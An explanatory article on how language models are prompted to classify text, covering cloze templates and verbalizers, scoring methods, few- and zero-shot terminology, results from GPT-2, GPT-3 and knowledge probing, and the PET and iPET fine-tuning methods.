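# Cloze questions, examples and instructions: how language models are prompted to do new tasks

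## How a language model can be made to classify text

Prompting means getting a language model to do a task by writing the task out as text. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in context, and the prompt is the whole text that a person gives it. To sort restaurant reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, for example, a person can add an unfinished sentence to each review and see which word the model gives the highest probability of completing it. The practice spread after 2020. Before that, people usually adapted a model to a new task by training it further on thousands of hand-labelled examples.

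Researchers have prompted models to do tasks such as translation and arithmetic, but much of the evidence about prompting comes from classification, where the answer is one of a short list of labels and correct answers are easy to count. Researchers disagree about whether success on a supposedly new classification task shows real transfer or only that the task resembles something in the training data. They also disagree about whether the results show that models respond to what a prompt means or to some other feature of its wording.

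### Pretraining

A language model is first pretrained on a large body of ordinary text. The training program hides a token, which is a word or a piece of one (BERT, an early model from Google, splits "scrolling" into "scroll" and "##ing"). The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the hidden one. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it gives the hidden token. Nobody has to label the text, so it can run to billions of words. A model with only this training is called a base model.

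Language models differ in which words they can use to make a guess. A masked model fills a blank using the words on both sides. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random for prediction and replaced most of them with a mask marker. Without the marker, each word in a network that uses context from both sides could indirectly "see itself" through its neighbours, which would make the guess trivial. A left-to-right model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, predicts each token from the earlier ones alone. It can therefore write text by repeatedly producing a token and appending it. Some later models combine the two designs, using one part to process the prompt and another to produce the answer from left to right.

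Models that used the context on both sides of a word seemed better at classification at first. The smaller BERT and the first GPT were nearly the same size and design, except that GPT used only the context before a word. BERT averaged 79.6 on a standard collection of language tasks, and GPT averaged 75.1. BERT had also trained on more text and on an extra exercise with sentence pairs, but Devlin and colleagues ran further tests and attributed most of the gain to the sentence-pair exercise and the two-sided context.

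In 1953 Wilson Taylor introduced the "cloze procedure", which measures how readable a passage is by having people guess words deleted from it. He took the name from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to complete a familiar but broken pattern. Matuschak, in notes on Taylor's *“Cloze Procedure”*, points out that Taylor meant words to be deleted at random, whereas in school tests the examiner chooses each blank to check a piece of knowledge. BERT's pretraining, which hides words at random, is a cloze test in Taylor's sense. The "cloze questions" of the prompting literature are closer to the school test, because they put the blank exactly where the label should go.

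### Training a new output layer

From 2018 to 2020, researchers usually transferred what a language model had learned to a new task by fine-tuning it, that is, by continuing to train the pretrained weights on labelled examples of the task. BERT puts a special marker in front of every input, and its last layer produces a vector of *H* numbers for that marker (1,024 in the larger BERT). For a task with *K* labels, the researcher adds a table of *K* × *H* new weights, which turns the vector into *K* scores, one for each label. With two labels, this adds 2,048 weights to the larger model's roughly 340 million, and training adjusts all of them. Fine-tuning BERT took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

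The main difficulty was getting enough labeled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, that a task typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. One reason is that the new layer starts with no information about its labels. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) observed in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* that conventional classifiers convert label names into index numbers, so "sports" becomes 1 and the classifier can't use the word's meaning.

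In *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, Schick and Schütze (2020) ran this ordinary fine-tuning as a baseline on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. With ten labelled news items and four topics to choose from, the model scored 25.0%, the same as guessing. It scored 82.1% with fifty items and only 86.9% with a thousand. It needed far more data for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There it scored 34.2% with ten examples, 47.9% with a hundred and 73.1% with a thousand. The amount of labelled data a model needs when it isn't told what the task means therefore varies a good deal from task to task.

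They also give a small puzzle that shows why a task description should help. One review praises a pizza, another complains that better sushi costs half as much, and the two have different labels. A third review calls a pizza average and not worth the price. It should get the first review's label if the task is to tell pizza from sushi, but the second review's label if the task is to find reviews that mention prices. The two labeled examples fit either task, so a sentence describing the task is useful for choosing between them.

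### One review, four ways

Take an invented review, "The soup came cold and nobody apologised", and the labels positive and negative.

| Route | Text the model receives | Where the label comes from | The model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output layer | The soup came cold and nobody apologised. | The higher of two numbered outputs | Change, usually over thousands of examples |
| Cloze question | The soup came cold and nobody apologised. All in all, it was ___. | "great" or "terrible" in the blank | Can stay fixed |
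| Demonstrations | Best pizza in town. = positive. An hour's wait for burnt steak. = negative. The soup came cold and nobody apologised. = | The next word | Stay fixed |
| Instruction | Is the sentiment of this restaurant review positive or negative? The soup came cold and nobody apologised. | The next word | Can stay fixed |

Someone must choose two parts of the cloze question, the template and the verbalizer. The template, which Schick and Schütze call a pattern, is the fixed wording around the review. The one used here, "All in all, it was ___", is theirs. The verbalizer maps labels to words, here positive to "great" and negative to "terrible". For ratings from one to five stars, Schick and Schütze used "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". Another of their templates puts "It was ___" before the review. A masked model can use this template, but a left-to-right model would have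 to fill the blank before processing the review, so its prompts normally put the answer at the end.

Demonstrations are solved examples in the prompt that show both the task and the expected form of the answer, without any description. An instruction describes the task without giving examples. Instructions are harder for a base model to follow, because ordinary text seldom consists of a request followed by a one-word reply. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) considered their own base model unsuited to plain instructions, so they used instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions.

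The routes also mix. An instruction can precede demonstrations, and pattern-exploiting training (PET), Schick and Schütze's method, fine-tunes a model on cloze questions.

### From scores to a label

At the blank, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any number. The classifier looks up the scores of the label words and ignores the rest. Write *s*(*l*) for the score of the word that stands for label *l*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

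$$q(l)=\frac{e^{s(l)}}{\sum_{l'} e^{s(l')}}$$

Suppose the model gives "terrible" a score of 3.0 and "great" a score of 1.0. Then *e*³ is about 20.1 and *e*¹ is about 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.88 for negative and 0.12 for positive. Scores of 13.0 and 11.0 would give the same result, because only the gap between the scores matters.

The 0.88 is the share of the two words' combined probability that belongs to "terrible", so it is little guide to how likely the model was to produce either word. "Disappointing" may have been more likely than both. If "terrible" had a probability of 0.022 over the whole vocabulary and "great" had 0.003, the classifier would still give 0.88 and 0.12.

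Many answers run to several tokens, and then a single lookup will not do. Rank classification scores each allowed answer as a continuation of the prompt *x*. It takes the probability of the answer's first token, then of the second given the first, and so on, and adds up the logarithms:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

The method selects the answer with the highest total log-likelihood. This tends to favor short answers, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Suppose the choice for the cold soup is between "great", one token with probability 0.04, and "not worth the price", four tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 (these numbers are also invented). The longer answer has a probability of 0.024, so the method selects "great". Dividing each log-likelihood by the number of tokens reverses the order, with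 −0.93 per token for the longer answer and −3.22 for "great".

There is no settled rule for scoring answers of different lengths, which makes published figures harder to compare. Brown and colleagues compared likelihood per token on most tasks. On three datasets, where it helped on development data, they instead divided an answer's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which offsets the advantage of phrases that are common anyway. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) used the total log-likelihood for its model T0, for simplicity. *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (2022) tested T0 with the average per token. The total and the average can give the same model different accuracies unless every answer is one token long.

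Synonyms cause a different problem. Wei and colleagues noted that if a model has many ways of saying yes, the probability spreads over all of them, and the exact word "yes" may be less probable than "no". They therefore listed the permitted answers at the end of the prompt.

Ranking also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher mathematics with three answers per question, ranks the answers by length-normalised log-likelihood for open-weight models and uses generated text for closed ones. The two kinds of model are therefore scored differently on the same questions.

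### What "few-shot" and "zero-shot" mean

Both terms have more than one meaning, and papers do not always say which they intend.

Brown and colleagues use "few-shot" to mean that the prompt contains some demonstrations, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, while the weights stay fixed. This is few-shot prompting, also known as in-context learning. Schick and Schütze use the term to mean that training on a small set of labelled examples updates the weights, which is few-shot fine-tuning.

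Either kind of few-shot learning may also depend on more labelled data than the name suggests. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that researchers often used a large labelled validation set to choose their prompts and training settings. They call this "tuned" few-shot learning and reserve "true" few-shot learning for cases where only the few examples are available. The objection seems fair, because someone who has a thousand labelled examples for choosing a prompt could have trained on them.

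Zero-shot prompting gives the model no demonstrations and no training on the task, but "the task" can mean a single dataset or a whole kind of task. In the looser sense, the model has had no labelled examples from the dataset it is tested on. In the stricter sense, it has had none from any dataset for that kind of task. A model fine-tuned on one NLI dataset and tested on another is therefore zero-shot only in the looser sense. Wei and colleagues used the stricter sense. Before testing on NLI, they removed every NLI dataset from the instruction tuning, along with the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar to NLI. Yin and colleagues made a similar distinction for labels. Under their restrictive definition, a classifier trains on some of the labels and first sees the others at test time. Under their wider definition, it never sees labelled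 data for the task.

Even the strict sense covers only deliberate training. Sanh and colleagues point out that a pretraining corpus may well include web pages of trivia questions and answers, which amount to labelled training data for question answering. Brown and colleagues meant their terms to leave open whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one that appeared in its training data.

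### The recurring datasets

- AG News tests whether a model can assign a news item, given its title and a short description, to world, sports, business or science and technology. Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built it with 120,000 training and 7,600 test items.
- MNLI tests three-way natural language inference across ten genres of English. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, showed annotators a line of text and had them write one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be and one that was definitely incorrect.
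- RTE tests the same skill with two labels, entailment or not, on about 2,500 training pairs from a series of annual competitions.
- SuperGLUE tests general language understanding through eight tasks, RTE among them; the others include yes/no questions about a passage, finding what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart two senses of a word.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled *SuperGLUE* because models had already passed the estimated human score on its predecessor, GLUE. In RTE, one of its tasks, a model must judge whether a hypothesis follows from a text. In one example, the text is a report that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and the hypothesis is that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The hypothesis is true but doesn't follow from the text, so the right label is "not entailment". A prompt for such a pair can be a simple question,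 such as "If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}?", one of the templates in Sanh and colleagues' collection.

Several of these test sets are small. RTE has 300 test items in SuperGLUE, so three more right answers raise accuracy by one percentage point. CommitmentBank, another of the eight tasks, has 57 development items, so one more right answer raises accuracy by almost two points. A gap of a point or two between prompting methods on such data is weak evidence that one of them is better.

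## 2017 to 2020: Asking a pretrained model directly, from first tests to GPT-3

By 2017 researchers had some evidence that a language model could do a particular task with little or no labelled data for it. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), cites two results from that year as forerunners, one on commonsense reasoning and one on sentiment analysis. By 2020 a single model with fixed weights was doing dozens of tasks from prompts alone, some well and some no better than guessing.

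### Choosing between two sentences

The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of 273 questions about pronouns. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader must say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so grammar alone doesn't determine the answer. The set is also far too small to train a neural network on. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, trained without labelled questions. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and compared the probabilities that a language model gave the two resulting sentences.

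The obvious score is the probability of the whole sentence. Trinh and Le generally got better results from a partial score, which counts only the words after the candidate. For a candidate *c* in position *k* of a sentence of *n* words, the partial score is

$$P(w_{k+1},\dots,w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1},c)$$

Partial scoring helps because some nouns are rarer than others. In an invented example, a model gives "the trophy" a probability of 0.0001 after "because" and "the suitcase" 0.001. It then gives "is too big" a probability of 0.002 after "the trophy" and 0.0005 after "the suitcase". The whole-sentence score is higher for the suitcase, by five to two, only because "trophy" is the rarer word. The partial score leaves out the probability of the noun, so it is higher for the trophy.

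One of their models, trained on books, got 53.8% of the questions right using the score for whole sentences and 56.4% using the partial score, a difference of seven questions. Ten models together got 61.5%. The best earlier system, which used labelled data and a hand-built knowledge base, got 52.8%. Guessing gives 50%.

Trinh and Le's headline figure of 63.7% needs more caution. They reached it by adding four models trained on nearly a million web documents, which they had selected for sharing the most wording with the test questions. They didn't use the answers to select the documents, but a single model trained on them scored 62.6%, which beat the combination of the ten earlier models. Because they chose the training text with the test in view, the result isn't quite a test of what a general model already contains.

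To see which words most affected each decision, Trinh and Le divided each word's probability under the right candidate by its probability under the wrong one, and took the two words with the highest ratios. In 115 of 178 correctly answered questions, these included the special word, such as "big", that decides the answer. They took this as a sign that the models had a good grasp of commonsense knowledge. That seems too strong, since only three words follow the pronoun in the trophy sentence, and two picked at random would include "big" two times out of three. A short commentary, *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018), rejected the whole approach, arguing that data-driven methods cannot be serious models of the reasoning involved.

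Scores on the test kept rising, whatever they measured. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues got 72.5% by fine-tuning BERT on similar pronoun problems. A 2022 paper was titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

### GPT-2 and the tasks hidden in web text

Radford and colleagues, at OpenAI, called Trinh and Le's choice of documents pragmatic but wanted to avoid assuming which tasks a model would face. They gathered about 8 million web pages by following links posted on the forum site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three "karma", the site's measure of users' approval. They trained models of four sizes on this text. The largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion weights.

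Radford and colleagues started from the observation that a system for many tasks must condition its output on the task as well as the input, modelling *p*(output | input, task). The task can itself be text. In 2018, McCann and colleagues had already trained a model on sequences made up of an instruction such as "translate to french", an English text and its French version. Radford and colleagues pointed out that similar sequences occur naturally on the web. One page in their collection quoted a Canadian candidate's post in French and continued "which translates as", followed by the English, so a model that predicts the words after that phrase is translating.

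Radford and colleagues also argued formally that a model that predicted all of the text as well as possible would predict the answers to tasks in it as well as possible. This is because supervised training on a task scores a model only on the tokens of the answer, while language modelling scores it on every token, including those in the answer. In practice, training may stop far short of the best possible prediction. In preliminary experiments, large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. Radford and colleagues also speculated that a big enough model would begin to infer and perform tasks that appear in ordinary web pages.

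OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-2 with prompts that resembled the places where each task occurs naturally. For summaries, they added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles, because writers often put this shorthand for "too long; didn't read" before a summary. They kept the first three sentences that GPT-2 produced. Adding the hint raised the average score on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, from 15.0 to 21.4. The summaries were still poor. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and GPT-2 often confused details such as how many cars had crashed.

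The model did better on CoQA, a set of conversations in which one person asks another questions about a document. The prompt contained the document, the conversation so far and a final "A:". GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. This matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. But a supervised system based on BERT came close to the human score of 89. GPT-2 also seemed to rely on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with some name from the document.

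For translation, Radford and colleagues filled the prompt with pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" and ended it with a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, the usual measure of overlap with a human translation, from English to French, and 11.5 in the other direction. The best system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5. GPT-2's low scores are still interesting because the team had tried to remove non-English pages from the training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. On factual questions from Google searches, also with example pairs in the prompt, GPT-2 got 4.1% right and the smallest model less than 1%.

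GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the Winograd questions, seven points above Trinh and Le, without training documents chosen for the purpose. OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), attributed the results on tasks such as summarising simply to prompting the trained model in the right way, but acknowledged that specialised systems still did better. The GPT-2 paper called zero-shot performance far from usable in practice. The results were promising because scores rose with model size on nearly every task.

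### Probing for facts

Prompts can also show which facts a model learned in pretraining. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues turned facts from several databases into cloze questions, such as "Dante was born in ___", and called the collection LAMA ("language model analysis"). They wrote one template by hand for each relation, such as place of birth. No verbalizer was needed, because the missing word was the answer. Every answer was a single token, and each model ranked about 21,000 candidates. Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the blank correctly. They mainly tested BERT and older models, since OpenAI had not released the large GPT-2.

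On the largest set, with 41 relations from Wikidata, the larger BERT ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. For comparison, Petroni and colleagues ran a program that extracts facts from sentences, and gave it sentences known to state the facts, which BERT did not have. The program scored 33.8% under a generous rule that gave it credit for the right answer if it had found any relation of the right type in the sentence, even with the wrong subject.

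BERT's accuracy varied widely between kinds of relation. Always answering with the most common object for a relation, such as the most common birthplace, scores 22.0%. BERT did hardly better than this on relations where each side can have many partners (24.3% against 22.0%). On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", it scored 74.5%, while the frequency method scored 1.8%. BERT had clearly stored something about capitals, but knowing which answers are common could account for much of its score on many of the other relations.

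Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores as a lower bound, because another template might have found a fact that theirs missed. A more diverse set of prompts did later raise BERT's scores significantly, as *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes. But a score can also overstate a model's knowledge. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned only which names tend to occur together.

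*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tested this by altering the questions. One version added a negation to each template. Another took questions that BERT had answered correctly and put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". A review of this research, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), concluded that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements, and that it could get some answers right from superficial word cues.

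### Turning labels into hypotheses

A cloze question works best when one word can stand for the label. Yin and colleagues wanted a classifier that could take any label, including phrases such as "search and rescue" or "regime change", without examples of it. They turned each label into a sentence (the hypothesis) and used a model trained on natural language inference to judge whether the text (the premise) implied it.

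One of their examples is the fragment "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work", where the task is to name the emotion. The classifier puts each emotion into "this text expresses ___" and runs the model once for each. Suppose it gives these probabilities of entailment:

| Hypothesis | Probability of entailment (invented) |
|---|---|
| This text expresses fear | 0.71 |
| This text expresses anger | 0.58 |
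| This text expresses sadness | 0.22 |
| This text expresses joy | 0.02 |

Two hypotheses pass 0.5. The task allows one label, so the classifier takes the higher, fear, which is also the label in the dataset. In symbols, with *h*(*l*) for the hypothesis made from label *l*, it chooses

$$\hat{l}=\arg\max_{l} P(\text{entailment}\mid x,\,h(l))$$

The four probabilities add up to more than one because the model scores each hypothesis separately, whereas the label words in a cloze question share a fixed total. The classifier can therefore return "none" when no hypothesis passes, or keep several labels when several apply, as when people in a disaster need both water and shelter. The drawback is that the model must run once for every label.

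Yin and colleagues trained three copies of BERT, each on a different entailment dataset of premises and hypotheses, and combined them. They tested the combined model on three tasks for which it had no labelled examples: sorting Yahoo questions into ten topics, and labelling text with nine emotions or eleven kinds of need or emergency. The strongest model they compared it with was a BERT model trained to match Wikipedia articles with their categories. The Wikipedia model did better on topics, 52.1% to 45.7%, which its training helps explain, since Wikipedia's categories are mostly topics. The combined model did better on emotions, 25.2 to 21.2, and on emergencies, 38.0 to 27.7. (These are weighted F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and missed labels.) An emotion score of 25.2 is still low, though older methods that matched the meanings of individual words scored 8.0 or less.

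The individual copies were erratic. The one trained on RTE scored 37.2 on emergencies and 12.6 on emotions, while the one trained on MNLI scored 15.4 and 22.3. RTE is a tiny fraction of MNLI's size, so the amount of NLI data can't explain both differences. The wording of the hypothesis also affected accuracy. Replacing the label's name with a dictionary definition ("an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition" for sports) lowered the MNLI copy's accuracy on topics from 43.4% to 17.2%.

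Other researchers adopted the method widely, according to *Uncovering Agendas* (2024), which used it to detect agendas in French and English social media posts. The method needs labelled data, though only for NLI. Because the model applies one trained skill to new labels, its success is weaker evidence of what pretraining alone provides.

### GPT-3

Brown and colleagues went back to a base model with GPT-3, which has a broadly similar design to GPT-2 but 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many. They also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million weights up, to see how size affected performance.

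Brown and colleagues placed a one-shot setting between zero-shot and few-shot prompting. It used an instruction and a single demonstration, which is how people often explain a job to a human worker. Their few-shot prompts held as many demonstrations as would fit, sometimes with an instruction. By these definitions, GPT-2's translation test was few-shot, since its prompt held example pairs. They noted that earlier writers had called such tests "zero-shot transfer" because the weights stayed fixed, and they introduced the finer terms to end the confusion. They also conceded that zero-shot prompts can be unfairly hard, since even a person asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" might not know which columns to include.

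The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, limited the number of demonstrations. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations along with the question. With a hundred, each gets about 20 tokens, which is enough for an unscrambled word but not for a passage with questions. On SuperGLUE, 32 was about the most that would reliably fit. The researchers usually drew new demonstrations at random from the training set for each test question. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always, so where they could, the researchers tried several numbers on development data and kept the best. Perez, Kiela and Cho later objected to this kind of tuning.

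For multiple-choice questions the researchers used rank classification, normally with the average per token. The three datasets on which they divided by the answer's probability after a bare "Answer: " instead were ARC and OpenBookQA, which contain science questions, and RACE, a set of English reading exams:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid \text{“Answer: ”})}$$

Suppose the question is which gas makes up most of the air, and the model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.30 and "nitrogen" 0.20. After "Answer: " alone, without the question, it gives them 0.0006 and 0.0002 (these numbers are also invented). Dividing each word's first probability by its second gives "oxygen" a score of 500 and "nitrogen" 1,000, so the answer chosen is "nitrogen". "Oxygen" is the more likely word in general, but the question raised the probability of "nitrogen" by a larger factor.

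### Where GPT-3 did well and badly

The table shows results on five datasets. TriviaQA and WebQuestions contain factual questions, and QuAC, like CoQA, contains conversational questions about a text. The RACE figures are for the high-school exams.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| TriviaQA (%) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
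| WebQuestions (%) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| QuAC (F1) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE, high school (%) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

GPT-2 had scored 55 on CoQA. GPT-3 scored 26.5 points higher without any demonstrations, and demonstrations added only 3.5 more, so nearly all of the progress came from the larger model and its training. The TriviaQA result is more striking because GPT-3, using only its weights and a prompt, beat the fine-tuned system that scored 68.0% and could search 21 million documents for each answer.

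On WebQuestions, by contrast, the score almost tripled from zero-shot to few-shot. The demonstrations are very unlikely to have supplied the facts. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike the training text, and that the model adapted to them.

Results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, show how the format of a prompt affects performance. Most of GPT-2's errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the sentence had to stop. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as cloze questions and put solved ones in the prompt, which raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4%. With only one solved example, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than zero-shot, perhaps because one example was not enough to establish the pattern.

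The same cloze format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points. More broadly, the gap between zero-, one- and few-shot scores often grew with model size, which Brown and colleagues took as a possible sign that larger models are better at using what is in the prompt. Few-shot scores averaged over 42 benchmarks also rose faster with size than zero-shot scores, although Brown and colleagues cautioned against treating that average as a rigorous measure. Part of the growth in the gap is unsurprising, since a small model that guesses in every setting will score about the same in all of them. Even the full-size model did not always clearly benefit from demonstrations. On the original Winograd questions, GPT-3 scored 88.3% zero-shot, 89.7% one-shot and 88.6% few-shot, though these results were marked with an asterisk because some of the questions had appeared in its training text.

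GPT-3 did far worse than fine-tuned systems on QuAC and RACE, and demonstrations barely helped. It also did poorly on NLI. On ANLI, an NLI dataset of questions selected to be hard for models, every version smaller than the full GPT-3 scored about 33%, which is chance with three labels. With demonstrations, the full model closed almost half the gap between chance and the best result on the third and final round of questions. On SuperGLUE's test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, again chance, even after the researchers had tried several phrasings.

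Many of these tasks require comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's left-to-right design caused the failures, since a model that uses context on both sides of a word might be better at going back and comparing. They had no such model of similar size to test this on. The failures also make overall averages hard to interpret. With 32 demonstrations per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT, but it scored higher on only four of the eight tasks.

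### Learning a task or recognising it

Brown and colleagues had good reason to stay neutral on whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training text, because the answer probably differs between tasks. At one end of the range they described, the training text contains demonstrations just like those in the test. Further along, the task appears in the training text in another format, or the model adapts a general skill such as question answering to a particular style. At the far end, the model learns a skill entirely from the prompt. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, since no one could learn French from 64 sentence pairs. Using an invented word after one definition looks more like new learning. Given that "to screeg" means to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed" at each other.

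Brown and colleagues' best evidence for learning came from artificial puzzles. In one, the model had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved 8.3% of these zero-shot, 45.4% with one demonstration and 67.2% with a hundred. They concluded that the model seemed to learn the task at test time, since such puzzles were unlikely to be in the training text, though they couldn't be certain of that.

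The rise alone doesn't show that GPT-3 learned to strip out stray characters from the demonstrations. A base model follows instructions poorly, so GPT-3 may already have had the ability and needed the demonstrations to identify the task. Demonstrations also weren't enough for every simple rule. GPT-3 solved 0.09% of puzzles with a word spelled backwards zero-shot, and 0.44% with a hundred demonstrations. Reversal is harder for the model than for a person because it processes text in chunks of several letters.

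## 2020 to 2021: Fine-tuning small models on cloze questions

Pattern-exploiting training (PET), Schick and Schütze's method, phrases the task as a cloze question and fine-tunes a masked model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3 on the labelled examples. It keeps the layer that filled blanks in pretraining, so it adds no new weights and can build on what the model has already learned about answer words such as "great" and "terrible".

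### Training on one template

For natural language inference, one template puts the blank between the two sentences, as in "Mia likes pie? ___, Mia hates pie". The verbalizer maps entailment to "Yes", contradiction to "No" and neither to "Maybe". The softmax turns the scores of these words into a probability *q* for each label. Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for a text *x* with the correct label *l*\* is

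$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log q(l^{*}\mid x)$$

Suppose the model gives "terrible" a probability of 0.88 for the review of the cold soup. The loss is 0.13 if the label is negative and about 2.1 if it is positive, so training would change the weights much more with a positive label.

A model that trains on ten examples can lose much of what it learned in pretraining, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Schick and Schütze therefore kept part of the pretraining exercise going. The training program puts unlabelled texts into the template, hides random words and trains the model to restore them, but leaves the label's blank alone. The total loss is

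$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{MLM}},\qquad \alpha=0.0001$$

where *L*<sub>MLM</sub> is the loss on the hidden words. The weight *α* is so small because this loss starts out a few orders of magnitude larger than the other. The extra exercise helped a great deal with ten labelled examples. With more examples it helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy, except on MNLI, where it always helped.

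### Combining several templates

Someone with ten labelled examples has no reliable way to tell a good template from a bad one. On Yelp restaurant reviews, with ratings from one to five stars, four templates averaged 33.8% before any training, and the best one scored 40.8%. PET avoids the choice by fine-tuning a separate model for each template (in practice three, because results vary between runs) and averaging their scores:

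$$s(l\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{p} w_p\, s_p(l\mid x)}{\sum_{p} w_p}$$

Here *s<sub>p</sub>* is the score from the model for template *p*. The weight *w<sub>p</sub>* is the template's accuracy on the labelled examples before training.

In an invented example with two models, the first gives "terrible" a score of 5 and "great" a score of 1, and its template had an accuracy of 80%. The second gives them scores of 1 and 3, and its template had an accuracy of 40%. Weighted by accuracy, the average scores are 3.67 for "terrible" and 1.67 for "great". The softmax would turn these into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but PET first divides the scores by a "temperature" of 2, which halves the gap between them and gives 0.73 and 0.27.

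The combined models label 10,000 unlabelled texts for each label of the task. They give each text soft labels, which are probabilities for every label instead of a single answer. Finally, an ordinary classifier with a new output layer trains on these texts. This single model replaces the dozen or so earlier ones and needs no template.

With ten labelled Yelp reviews, fine-tuning gave 39.6% accuracy with the worst template and 52.4% with the best. The averaged models scored 51.7% and the final classifier 52.9%, so PET did slightly better than someone who happened to pick the best template. Weighting the models hardly mattered, since the final classifier scored 52.7% with a plain average.

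### Growing the training set

In PET, the models for different templates never learn from each other, and a bad template can add many wrong labels to the final training set. Schick and Schütze's iterative version, iPET, trains several generations of models. For each model, a random quarter of the others label new texts, and texts they label with high confidence are more often chosen for training. The model then trains again on the original examples plus the new ones. Each generation's training set is five times as large as the previous one, so ten labelled examples grow to 50, 250 and 1,250. When Schick and Schütze skipped the middle generations and used a large set right away, accuracy fell, probably because the early models mislabelled too many texts.

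The table gives accuracy in per cent for RoBERTa-large, averaged over three runs. The MNLI figures are for "matched" test pairs, which come from the same genres as the training pairs.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | PET | iPET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 10 | 21.1 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Yelp | 1,000 | 63.0 | 64.8 | – |
| MNLI | 100 | 47.9 | 74.7 | 78.4 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 73.1 | 85.3 | – |
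| AG News | 10 | 25.0 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| AG News | 1,000 | 86.9 | 86.9 | – |

On MNLI, PET did better with a hundred examples than ordinary fine-tuning did with a thousand. On AG News, its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was very large with ten examples but disappeared with a thousand, because news topics are easy to learn from examples alone and PET improved little after the first ten. iPET reached 87.5% accuracy on AG News with no human-labelled examples, by having pretrained models label the first ten before any fine-tuning.

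The gain persisted with larger training sets on x-stance, a set of comments on political questions in which the model must tell whether the writer is in favour. With 1,000 German examples, PET raised a multilingual model's F1 score from 43.3 to 66.4. With all 33,850 examples, it still added 1.3 points.

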